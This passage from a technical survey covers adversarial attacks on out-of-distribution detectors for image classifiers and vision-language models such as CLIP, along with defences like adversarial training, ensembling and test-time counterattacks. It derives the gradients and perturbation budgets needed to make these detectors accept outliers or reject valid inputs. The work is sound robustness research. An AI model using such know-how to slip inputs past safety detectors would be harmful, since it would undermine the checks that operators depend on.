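The KL term is zero if the perturbation leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and grows as the perturbed probabilities move away from the clean ones. Suppose a network with two classes gives a clean image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the worst perturbation changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL term is 0.23. If it swaps them, the term is 1.76. With β = 6, the penalties are 1.4 and 10.5, compared with a classification loss of 0.1 on the clean image. Increasing β makes the network more robust but less accurate.

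Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) extends TRADES to recover some of the lost accuracy. It adds training images with the adversarial perturbation doubled, x + 2δ, and labels each with the class that an ordinary network predicts for x + δ. This discourages the robust network from keeping its predictions constant well beyond the perturbation budget.

### What the training constrains

Standard adversarial training limits how far an attacker can lower MSP on a training image. If the worst-case loss for that image is c, the correct class has a probability of at least e^(−c) under every allowed perturbation. With c = 0.5, MSP cannot fall below about 0.61. TRADES limits changes in both directions. If the KL term never exceeds κ, no class probability can change by more than √(κ/2), which is 0.1 for κ = 0.02.

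These limits hold only partly for new images. The CIFAR-10 network that Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained with TRADES classified 81% of clean test images correctly, but only 48% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An attack could therefore overturn a correct prediction for about a third of the test images.

Neither objective includes outliers, and ordinary training does not either, so any protection around outliers must be a side effect. That is plausible because the same layers process every image, and adversarial training discourages the classifier from relying on the non-robust features that an attacker would otherwise add to an outlier.

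### An example in two dimensions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the gap with inputs that have two coordinates instead of thousands of pixels. There are two ID classes and two regions of outliers:

| Region | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Class 1 | −3 to 0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
| Outliers, upper left | −7 to −4 | 4 to 7 |
| Outliers, lower right | 4 to 7 | −7 to −4 |

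The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1.5. If each region grows by that amount on every side, the regions of the two classes touch but don't overlap, so near-perfect robustness is possible.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained four small networks on these data. All four learned to classify the ID points and to give nearly uniform probabilities on unperturbed outliers. They differed only in where a TRADES-style penalty applied. The detector accepts a point if its MSP is at least 0.9.

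| Robustness penalty | Attacks on ID points | Attacks on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some succeed | Some succeed |
| ID points only | Fail | Some succeed |
| Outliers only | Some succeed | Fail |
| Both | Fail | Fail |

The network trained without a penalty classifies and detects perfectly when it is not attacked. A penalty on ID points alone is not enough to make detection robust. For example, an attack can move the class 0 point (0, 4) left to (−1.5, 4) and the outlier (−4, 4) right to (−2.5, 4). Training with the ID penalty makes the network confident at −1.5 and uncertain at −4, but does not determine where between them its confidence drops. If MSP stays above 0.9 as far as −3, the detector accepts the attacked outlier at −2.5. A penalty on the outliers extends the uncertain region to −2.5, so the detector rejects the attacked outlier.

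Azizmalayeri and colleagues built a similar example with a network that directly separates ID points from outliers. When they attacked only ID points during training, the accepted region around those points grew, especially on sides with no outliers. When they attacked only outliers, the accepted region shrank. This made the network slightly more robust to attacks on outliers but could make it less robust to attacks on ID points.

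The example of Lyons Keenan and colleagues gives adversarial training on ID points alone an advantage, because the network is also trained on clean outliers, which a post-hoc detector's backbone normally is not. But a network with two inputs cannot show how much robustness carries over to outliers in an image classifier, where the layers share many features.

### Post-hoc scores on robust backbones

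Lyons Keenan and colleagues also attacked detectors on image classifiers they had trained robustly on ID images alone. They used GEN for the CIFAR datasets and MSP for Tiny ImageNet and the German traffic signs. The attacks took 40 steps, with a budget of 2/255 for Tiny ImageNet and 8/255 for the rest. The table gives AUROC averaged over five or six outlier datasets, except for the traffic signs, which were tested only against textures.

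| ID dataset | Training | No attack | Outliers attacked | ID images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | HAT | 76.3% | 62.6% | 58.2% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 69.5% | 48.7% | 47.6% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT | 69.7% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 29.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 64.7% | 45.4% | 46.2% | 28.8% |
| German traffic signs | TRADES | 93.8% | 76.2% | 82.7% | 59.5% |

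Robust training raises AUROC under attack. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES figures are higher than those Stoica and colleagues got for GEN on ordinary ResNet-18 networks, by 57 points under attacks on outliers and 32 points under attacks on ID images. The comparison is not exact, because the two groups trained their networks differently and only Stoica and colleagues attacked GEN directly. A direct attack might lower the TRADES figures further, but it would have to do far more damage to close the 57-point gap.

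Adversarial training gives the larger gain against attacks on outliers, although it never included outliers. The CIFAR-10 TRADES network's AUROC falls 11 points from its clean value when the attacker perturbs outliers and 14 when the attacker perturbs ID images. The two losses are also nearly equal on CIFAR-100. So in these image classifiers, robustness carries over to outliers much better than the two-dimensional example suggests. The results under attack are weak largely because detection is already poor without an attack.

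Whether the scores are useful depends on the task. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, an AUROC of 61% is barely above a fail. The corresponding FPR95 for TRADES on CIFAR-10 averages 78% under attack and is already 67% without one. Under any definition of FPR95, this means that a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly misclassifies more than three quarters of the other group under attack. On CIFAR-100, every attack pushes AUROC below 50%. The same happens on Tiny ImageNet at a quarter of the usual attack budget, even with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

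The CIFAR-10 average also combines very different results for different outliers. With GEN on the TRADES network, AUROC for house numbers falls from 80% to 67% when the attacker perturbs them. For handwritten digits, it is only 52% before an attack and 46% after one. Even before an attack, GEN does little better than guessing at telling these digits from photographs of animals and vehicles, which people do easily.

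Traffic signs are the exception, with AUROC between 76% and 83% under one-sided attacks. Detection is easier there even before any attack, because surface textures look very different from traffic signs. Attacking both kinds of image still lowers AUROC to 60%.

Training on perturbed outliers as well improves robustness further, to around 80% under one-sided attacks on CIFAR-10, but requires retraining the network with a collection of outliers.

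### The 2022 tests

Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already tested several scores on robust backbones three years earlier. They trained the backbones at 8/255 and attacked each complete detector at the same budget, using eight outlier datasets. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset:

| Training | Score | No attack | Outliers attacked | ID images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
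| Standard adversarial | MSP | 73.5% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 17.4% |
| Standard adversarial | Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| Standard adversarial | Relative Mahalanobis | 83.6% | 52.3% | 43.6% | 15.1% |
| HAT | MSP | 77.0% | 54.8% | 56.0% | 32.5% |
| HAT | Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 58.6% | 57.2% | 36.9% |
| HAT | Relative Mahalanobis | 87.8% | 60.6% | 60.2% | 25.8% |

OpenMax, which estimates the probability that an image belongs to none of the known classes, was the best score under attack. With HAT, its AUROC was 65% under attacks on outliers and 61% under attacks on ID images. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score with HAT reached about 60% under both kinds of attack, and every other combination of these scores and backbones fell below 50%.

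These attacks took only ten steps from a single random start, so stronger ones might lower the figures. Even so, with HAT and attacked outliers, MSP's AUROC was 55% here, lower than the 63% for GEN in the later tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. The scores, outlier datasets and training details all differ, so the gap has no single obvious cause. The training method clearly matters, since HAT improved every AUROC in the table over standard adversarial training.

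The relative Mahalanobis score has the highest clean AUROC on both backbones, although it came last on the robust network of Lyons Keenan and colleagues. That network was also trained on outliers, whereas these backbones were not. Training on outliers, rather than adversarial training itself, may therefore hurt the relative score.

It is hard to judge from these scores alone how much of the robustness comes from the backbone, because the ordinarily trained networks in the 2022 comparison were vision transformers, which have a different architecture from the adversarially trained network. With the Mahalanobis score, a transformer had an AUROC of 49.5% when the attacker perturbed only outliers, three points below the adversarially trained network. When the attacker perturbed both outliers and in-distribution images, the transformer's AUROC was 0%, compared with 23% for the adversarially trained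 network.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with their detector, ATD, which trains a small network on the output of a frozen HAT backbone to separate ID features from outlier features. When they replaced this backbone with an ordinarily trained one, AUROC fell from 86% to 15% under attacks on outliers and from 94% to 71% without an attack. ATD needs outliers for training, so it is not a post-hoc detector in the usual sense, but the test shows that a robust detection stage cannot compensate for brittle features.

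Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found that earlier claims of robustness had relied on the wrong attack. OSAD, a 2020 defence, combines adversarial training on ID images with layers that remove noise from the features. Its developers had tested it only against attacks on the classifier. Its AUROC was 81% under such an attack but 54% under an attack on the detection score.

### The cost on unaltered images

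Some detectors are meant for robust backbones. For example, *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* recommends a robust backbone for PRO. Anyone who uses one also needs to know how it performs on ordinary images.

Krumpl and colleagues (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including 14 adversarially trained networks and a control with a perturbation budget of zero. The table shows the control and the five networks whose training limited the change to each pixel value. AUROC is averaged over 21 detectors and eight outlier datasets, without any attack.

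| Training budget | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 89% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87% |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 86% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 83% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 71% |

Adversarial training with perturbations of 8/255 lowers AUROC by 18 points. The drop on CIFAR-10 is about as large, since MSP reaches about 90% on ordinary networks and GEN reaches 72% on networks trained with TRADES. Training at 1/255 lowers AUROC by only three points, but the network is then trained only on much smaller perturbations.

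The detectors included in the average behave differently. Among networks no more accurate than the baseline, most of which are adversarially trained, MSP and GEN deteriorate sharply as accuracy falls, while the nearest-neighbour score and fDBD decline only modestly. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training shrinks the gaps between logits, which MSP and GEN depend on. The other two scores use distances in feature space, although fDBD also uses the logit gaps.

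Misclassified ID images explain part of the difference. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each score separates outliers from ID images that the network classifies correctly, and from those it gets wrong. Averaged over all 56 networks, the results for three scores were:

| Score | AUROC, correctly classified ID images | AUROC, misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% |
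| Gram matrices | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the share of images in each group. If these values stayed constant while accuracy fell from 75.9% to 54.6%, MSP's AUROC would drop by 4.9 points, the nearest-neighbour score's by 1.1 and the Gram score's by almost nothing. Without an attack, scores that do not depend on the classifier being right therefore suit a robust backbone better. But the extra mistakes cannot explain the whole loss, because detection also gets worse for the images that the network still classifies correctly.

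A less accurate network can detect out-of-distribution inputs as well as a more accurate one. Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), AUROC tends to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation is slightly negative (−0.08), and over all 56 networks it is close to zero. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, and an adversarially trained one, at 56%, both have an average AUROC of 74%.

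Networks with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they detect outliers. One trained on images with artificially altered textures classifies only 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly but has an average AUROC of 85%. The network adversarially trained at 4/255 classifies 64% correctly but has an average AUROC of 80%. This is only one pair of networks, but it suggests that adversarial training harms detection more than the loss of accuracy alone would explain.

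## Zero-shot detection with vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from varied images and their captions rather than from adversarially perturbed images. They detect ordinary outliers well using only a list of class names, but their broad training does not protect the scores from optimized perturbations. When Fort attacked such a detector with pixel changes of at most 1/255, its AUROC fell from 95% to below 10%.

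### How CLIP compares images with words

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks together on 400 million captioned images, pulling each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushing it away from those of other captions.

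CLIP compares an image with a phrase by computing their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the phrase with the highest similarity. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images of the classes.

Zero-shot detection changes the meaning of "out-of-distribution". Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that an outlier is now an image that fits none of the class names the user provides, regardless of what CLIP saw during training. Even if CLIP learned from thousands of pictures of bridges, a picture of a bridge is an outlier when the user lists only "dog", "cat" and "horse", and it becomes in-distribution if the user adds "bridge"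 to the list.

### Three scores from class names

Let v be the image embedding, t_i the text embeddings of the ID class names, and u_j the text embeddings of words for other things, all scaled to length 1. Let τ be the temperature.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| In-minus-out | $\max_i v^\top t_i - \max_j v^\top u_j$ |
| Maximum concept matching (MCM) | $\max_i e^{v^\top t_i/\tau} \,/\, \sum_k e^{v^\top t_k/\tau}$ |
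| Negative labels (NegLabel) | $\sum_i e^{v^\top t_i/\tau} \,/\, \big(\sum_i e^{v^\top t_i/\tau} + \sum_j e^{v^\top u_j/\tau}\big)$ |

The in-minus-out score, from 2021, was the first of the three. The operator must name the outliers in advance, which Miyai and colleagues consider infeasible in real applications. MCM requires only the names of the in-distribution classes. It is the softmax baseline with text embeddings in place of the last layer's weights.

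NegLabel selects its own words for things outside the ID classes. It ranks the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, by their similarity to the ID names and keeps the least similar 15% (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025, *NegRefine*). Negating the ID names does not work, because CLIP handles phrases such as "a photo without a dog" poorly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had to train a second text encoder for such phrases in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*.

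Suppose the ID names are "dog", "cat" and "horse", the other words are "bridge" and "lamp", and τ is 0.01. The table gives invented similarities for three images and the resulting scores.

| Image | Dog | Cat | Horse | Bridge | Lamp | In-minus-out | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| Bridge | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.0006 |
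| Bridge, attacked | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

MCM gives the unaltered bridge image a middling score because it only compares how well the ID names match the image relative to one another. The other two scores also use the image's strong match with "bridge", so they clearly reject it.

Negative labels help on real images too. Ansari and colleagues compared several scores on one CLIP model, with ImageNet as the ID dataset and no attack. NegRefine is their own improvement on NegLabel. The table gives AUROC for three of their four outlier sets and the average over all four:

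| Score | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | NINCO | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 94.6% | 92.0% | 74.3% | 86.0% |
| NegLabel | 99.5% | 93.7% | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| NegRefine | 99.6% | 95.0% | 81.9% | 91.8% |

### Moving the image embedding

An attacker can change v but not the text embeddings. These are the same for every image, so the attacker can compute them once and treat them as fixed targets. Let a be the best-matching ID name and b the best-matching other word. The gradient of the in-minus-out score with respect to v is

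$$
\nabla_v S = t_a - u_b
$$

so the attack moves the image embedding towards an ID name and away from the word that correctly describes the image. MCM's gradient has the same form as the softmax baseline's, with the text embeddings in place of the logit gradients.

For NegLabel it is easier to differentiate log(S/(1 − S)), which ranks images in the same order and does not saturate:

$$
\nabla_v \log\frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_i q_i\,t_i - \sum_j r_j\,u_j\Big)
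$$

The weights q are a softmax over the ID names alone, and r is a softmax over the negative labels alone. The attack therefore concentrates on the ID names that already match the image best and the negative labels that most strongly mark it as an outlier. Backpropagating any of these gradients through the image encoder gives the pixel gradient, and PGD then works as it does for other scores.

The attack only has to move the image embedding a short distance. In the example, it must raise the bridge image's in-minus-out score from −0.08 to 0.05. If the text embeddings for "dog" and "bridge" are 60° apart, rotating the image embedding by 7.5° is enough. The image embedding has to match "dog" somewhat better than "bridge", but it need not resemble the embedding of a typical dog image.

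A long list of negative labels only slightly increases the similarity to ID names that an image needs to score as ID. *OT-DETECTOR* (2025) reports that NegLabel uses ten times as many negative labels as ID names on ImageNet. If an image matched every label on both lists equally well, its score would be 1/11, or 9%. Raising its similarity to the ID names by τ log 10, or 0.023, would increase the score to 50%.

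Negative labels may even help an attacker who wants the detector to reject ID images. Ansari and colleagues show a daisy photograph whose similarity is 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy", and a beach photograph that matches "costa rica" better than "beach". An existing negative-label detector wrongly rejects both without any attack, and a small perturbation towards such a label could make it reject other ID images. NegRefine uses a language model to remove subcategories of the ID classes and proper nouns from the list of negative labels, which should make this attack harder.

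Keeping the exact prompt wording secret may not stop an attacker, even though the wording affects the score. According to *OT-DETECTOR*, NegLabel is highly sensitive to the template around the class name and works best with "the nice [CLASS]". But the class names are often easy to guess and WordNet is public, so an attacker can optimize against several likely templates at once. An attacker who matches the embedding of an ID image does not need the text at all.

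### Natural variation and optimized changes

Broad pretraining does help against changes that were not optimized to defeat the detector. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that CLIP detectors with ID and OOD prompts withstand common image noise but are sensitive to how the prompts are phrased. Robustness also depends on the score. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MCM deteriorated markedly when the ID images came from a different domain, while NegLabel did much better.

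In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) directly compare the effects of random and optimized changes on classification. CLIP classified an average of 61.5% of clean images correctly across 16 datasets. Random noise of up to 4/255 per pixel value left accuracy at 61.6%, but a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 reduced it to 2.7%.

The bridge example shows how both results are possible. CLIP models commonly take images with 150,528 colour values. If the score is roughly linear, an attacker who can change each value by up to 1/255 can raise the score by 0.13 when the gradients have an average size of only 0.00022 per value. If all the gradients had that size, random changes of 1/255 would typically move the score by about 0.0003.

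Training on more photographs does not rule out such gradients. Web photographs vary in lighting, style and quality, so the encoder learns to tolerate these variations, but the photographs do not include perturbations optimized against the finished encoder. The contrastive loss, like an ordinary classifier's loss, does not directly control the encoder's output for images close to a training image.

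### Fort's test of the in-minus-out score

Fort tested this weakness in 2022 with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, using the CIFAR-100 class names as the ID names and the CIFAR-10 class names as the other words. The attack followed the gradient of the in-minus-out score, with the same procedure used against the softmax baseline and the Mahalanobis scores. When each pixel could change by at most 1/255, AUROC fell from 94.68% to below 10%. Fort describes CLIP as by far the least robust technique in the study.

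The result is strong evidence that this detector fails, but weaker evidence that CLIP is more fragile than other backbones. The other scores used a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and CLIP had no such training, so the comparison changes the network as well as the score. The in-minus-out score may also be easier to attack because its gradient points along the difference between two fixed vectors. Running MCM and a Mahalanobis score on the same CLIP model would separate these explanations.

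The detector was also given the names of the outlier classes, an unusual advantage, but this did not help once the perturbation had moved the embeddings away from those names.

### Copying the features of an ID image

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether a much larger model would resist attacks better. They compared 25 backbones without an attack and attacked one of the best, CLIP ViT-G, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Without an attack, larger models detect outliers better. With ImageNet as the ID dataset and NINCO as the outliers, MCM's AUROC is 72% on a CLIP model with a base-size image encoder (86 million parameters) and 83% on ViT-G.

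Their attack ignores the detection score. For each outlier x, it picks a random ID training image x_t and searches for a perturbation that makes the two embeddings point in the same direction:

$$
\min_{\delta}\; -\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{smooth}}(\delta)
$$

Here f is the image encoder, and ℓ_smooth is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. The basic version sets λ to 0, and its perturbations are quite visible along the edges of the square patches into which the transformer divides an image. The smoothed version sets λ to 5,000 to suppress these edges.

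Adaloglou and colleagues perturbed 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in this way, with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset. They then measured AUROC for MCM and for a nearest-neighbour score, the highest cosine similarity to any ID training image:

| Score | No attack | Feature matching | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 87.6% | 50.3% | 55.8% |
| MCM | 94.2% | 49.5% | 51.9% |

For a matching attack like this one, an AUROC near 50% is close to complete success. These figures are therefore not evidence that ViT-G is more robust than the CLIP model in Fort's test, where the attack pushed the scores as high as possible.

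The match also holds when the target image is missing from the detector's stored training set. Adaloglou and colleagues removed each target before computing the nearest-neighbour score, and the outlier was still close enough to the other ID images to score as ID.

The measurements cover only two scores, but all three text-based scores depend on the embedding's direction, so the attack should affect them whatever prompts or negative labels the operator chooses. A score that also uses the embedding's length could still detect a difference, because cosine similarity ignores length.

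The perturbation size is less clear because Adaloglou and colleagues set no pixel budget. They limited only the number of steps, to 250, with a step-size parameter of 0.001. If every step moved a pixel value by about that much in the same direction, the total change would be 0.25, or 64/255. Most changes were probably much smaller, since the steps partly cancel, and the researchers describe them as invisible to people. Fort's test is still the better evidence for tiny perturbations. Inkawhich and colleagues found that feature matching also works on CLIP within a fixed budget of 16/255.

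### Newer encoders and negative labels

As of 2026, no published attack appears to perturb outliers to fool a negative-label score. The gradients above suggest such an attack would work, and feature matching should defeat these scores too, but nobody seems to have measured the perturbation budget required. The same gap exists for text-based detection on encoders newer than those attacked by Fort and by Adaloglou and colleagues.

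The closest recent experiments use other scores or other starting images. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) runs PGD directly against a nearest-neighbour score in novelty detection, a related task. That score compares image features with one another and uses no text.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, perturb ID images to change CLIP's predicted class, then test whether a detector can flag them. Their detector compares each image with 70 general phrases, such as names of animals and vehicles, and feeds summaries of the similarities into a small trained network. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, its AUROC was 99% when the attack targeted only the classifier. In a separate comparison where the attack also accounted for the detector, its AUROC was 82%.

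The same comparison included nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on CLIP embeddings. Across three detector-aware attacks, their AUROC averaged about 69% on CIFAR-10 and 73 to 74% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. These results are well above chance, but they don't show that the scores would detect attacked outliers, because an attacker who starts from an outlier doesn't also have to change the predicted class.

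### Adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Researchers have also applied adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder, leaving the text encoder as it was. TeCoA, the earliest of the methods considered here, trains the encoder to match perturbed images with the text for their correct class. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels. It keeps the embedding of a perturbed image close to the embedding f_0(x) that the original encoder gives the clean image:

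$$
\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \lVert f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]
$$

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of encoder on Tiny ImageNet with a budget of 1/255. They also trained PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that uses the original CLIP as a guide. The table gives classification accuracy averaged over 16 other datasets:

| Encoder | Clean images | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
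|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 40.3% | 26.5% | 6.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3% | 28.8% | 7.0% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |

The fine-tuned encoders resist attacks much better than the original but lose accuracy on clean images. According to *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), TeCoA generalizes poorly to classification tasks outside its fine-tuning data. On food photographs, for example, Xing and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell from 84% to 30% with TeCoA and to 55% with FARE. It is not settled which method is more robust under attack. In the *Robust CLIP* tests, a version of FARE trained at 4/255 was the most robust on average against attacks at 2/255 and slightly ahead of TeCoA against attacks at 4/255.

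No published study appears to test whether these encoders also make outlier detection more robust. There is reason to expect some benefit from FARE. If the scaled embedding of a perturbed image stays within distance r of the original clean embedding, each cosine similarity can change by at most r, and the in-minus-out score by at most 2r. An attack that needs to raise the score by 0.13 would fail if r were below 0.065.

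This bound holds for both ID images and outliers. FARE does not need a correct class for each image, so engineers can train it on any images, including ones that fit none of the eventual ID names. TeCoA has no target for such images. It is an open question how small r stays on outliers that the encoder never saw during fine-tuning.

The loss of clean accuracy is a reason for doubt, because a text-based detector depends on the encoder to recognise both the ID classes and inputs outside them. An encoder that confuses foods will probably also be poor at telling a listed food from an unlisted one. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning makes embeddings orders of magnitude less sensitive to small pixel changes. This protects against perturbations, but in their view it also makes the encoder less expressive.

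### Images that are falsely stable

Xing and colleagues propose a defence that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It relies on a measurement they call false stability. They add a small amount of random noise n to an image and compute how far the embedding moves relative to its length:

$$
\text{drift}(x) = \frac{\lVert f(x+n) - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}
$$

One experiment compared clean images with images that PGD had perturbed to raise the classification loss, using 100 random images from each of 16 datasets. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the attacked images drifted unusually little. With stronger noise, their drift grew disproportionately, while that of clean images grew more steadily.

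Their explanation is less convincing than the measurement. They argue that PGD moves an image along the directions to which the encoder responds most strongly, while random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But noise added to a clean image also has only a tiny component in any particular direction, so this alone does not explain why attacked images drift less.

The defence first adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures the embedding's drift. If the drift is at least 0.2, CLIP classifies the noisy image. If it is lower, the defence runs a few steps of PGD within the same budget to push the embedding as far as possible from its original position. This "counterattack" needs no label because it only has to move the image out of the region where the attacker left it.

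Two counterattack steps raised average accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, five steps raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 20.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 56.0%. In these tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but was unaware of the defence. Xing and colleagues derive an attack that includes an approximate counterattack step in its objective, but they report no results for it.

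All these tests measure classification of images that belong to one of the listed classes. No published work appears to test false stability or the counterattack with outliers, and the classification results do not imply success there. The attack in the experiments raises the loss for the correct class name, which an outlier does not have. An attack that pulls an outlier towards "dog" may or may not leave it in a similarly stable region.

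The counterattack could also cause false alarms. Pushing an attacked outlier's embedding away from "dog" would lower its detection score, as intended, but the same push would also lower the score of a real dog photograph that drifted little. On clean ImageNet images, only two steps reduced classification accuracy from 60% to 49%. A test on outliers would therefore need to report both how many attacked outliers the defended detector catches and how many clean ID images it rejects.

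## Ensembles, smoothing and other changes made at test time

The counterattack for CLIP does extra computation on each image without changing the network's weights. Similar defences for OOD detectors average the scores of two networks, search around an image for its lowest score, or score many noisy copies of it. Scoring noisy copies gives the largest gain. On CIFAR-10, under a score-raising attack at 8/255, it increases the softmax baseline's AUROC from 4% to 53%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The attack in that test was not adapted to the defence.

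### Averaging two networks

Fort runs an image through several networks and averages their detection scores:

$$
S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j(x)
$$

The test used two vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, both taking images of 224 by 224 pixels. One was ViT-L/16, and the other, R50+ViT-L/32, has convolutional layers in front of the transformer. The attack followed the gradient of the averaged score, so it targeted the defence itself. The table gives AUROC with 128 CIFAR-10 images as the outliers:

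| Score | Network | No attack | 1/255 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | ViT-L/16 | 97.72% | 56.14% | 41.58 |
| Mahalanobis | R50+ViT-L/32 | 96.95% | 54.94% | 42.01 |
| Mahalanobis | Both | 97.91% | 68.67% | 29.24 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | ViT-L/16 | 96.92% | 69.82% | 27.10 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | R50+ViT-L/32 | 97.09% | 68.53% | 28.56 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Both | 97.69% | 78.64% | 19.05 |

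Fort's own table prints the last loss as 9.05 points, which is a misprint, since 97.69 minus 78.64 is 19.05.

Averaging helps when the networks disagree about which pixel changes raise the score. If their gradients are g and g′, a full-size step raises the average by

$$
\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_i |g_i + g'_i|
$$

If two networks have identical gradients g and g′, their average score rises as much as the score of one network. If the gradients are unrelated but have the same typical size, their sum is only about √2 times as large as either one, so the average rises about 71% as much. For N unrelated networks the factor is 1/√N, so an attacker could make up for a second network with a budget about 1.4 times as large, and for 16 networks with a budget four times as large. Each added network also adds its full running time and memory use.

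Part of the measured gain may come from limiting the attack to 30 small steps, as in Fort's other attacks. When two networks' gradients for a pixel have opposite signs, the sign of the averaged gradient could flip more often, leaving more of the perturbation budget unused. Running a longer attack at both 1/255 and 8/255 would show how much of the gain remains.

### Searching for the lowest nearby score

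PRO, the detector introduced in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attacks every image it receives. Starting from the input x₀, it takes K small steps that lower the detection score and reports the lowest score along the way:

$$
x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla S(x_t)\big), \qquad S_{\text{PRO}}(x_0) = \min\{S(x_0),\dots,S(x_K)\}
$$

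The minimum is needed because a step can overshoot and raise the score. For GEN on CIFAR-10, the paper uses five steps of 0.001 on pixel values already rescaled for the network. With the usual CIFAR-10 rescaling, these add up to about 0.3/255 on the original scale. The steps must run one after another, and each needs a gradient.

PRO relies on outliers' scores falling further than ID scores. On unaltered images, this works best with few classes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, PRO raised GEN's AUROC from 90.3% to 91.8% and cut FPR95 from 41% to 30%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose by only 0.1 points, and on ImageNet it fell slightly. In the paper's experiments, ID scores became more sensitive as the number of classes grew, which removed the difference PRO relies on.

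Under attack, the result depends on which group falls further during the search. The scores below are invented:

| Attack | ID image, before → after search | Outlier, before → after search | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the ID image | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.40 | Only after the search |
| Raises the outlier | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.74 | Only before the search |

In the first row, the attacker has already lowered the ID image's score, so PRO can lower it only a little further, while it can still lower the untouched outlier's score a lot. In the second row, the attacker has moved the outlier to a point where its score falls slowly, and PRO's search lowers the ID image's score more.

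Stoica and colleagues tested PRO in both directions. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, when PRO is added to a score:

| ID dataset | Score | Raise, 2/255 | Raise, 4/255 | Raise, 8/255 | Lower, 2/255 | Lower, 4/255 | Lower, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GEN | +16.1 | +17.2 | +7.0 | +9.8 | +19.5 | +30.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | +5.4 | +4.1 | +1.8 | +6.4 | +13.5 | +18.6 |
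| CIFAR-100 | GEN | +4.4 | −0.5 | −1.9 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
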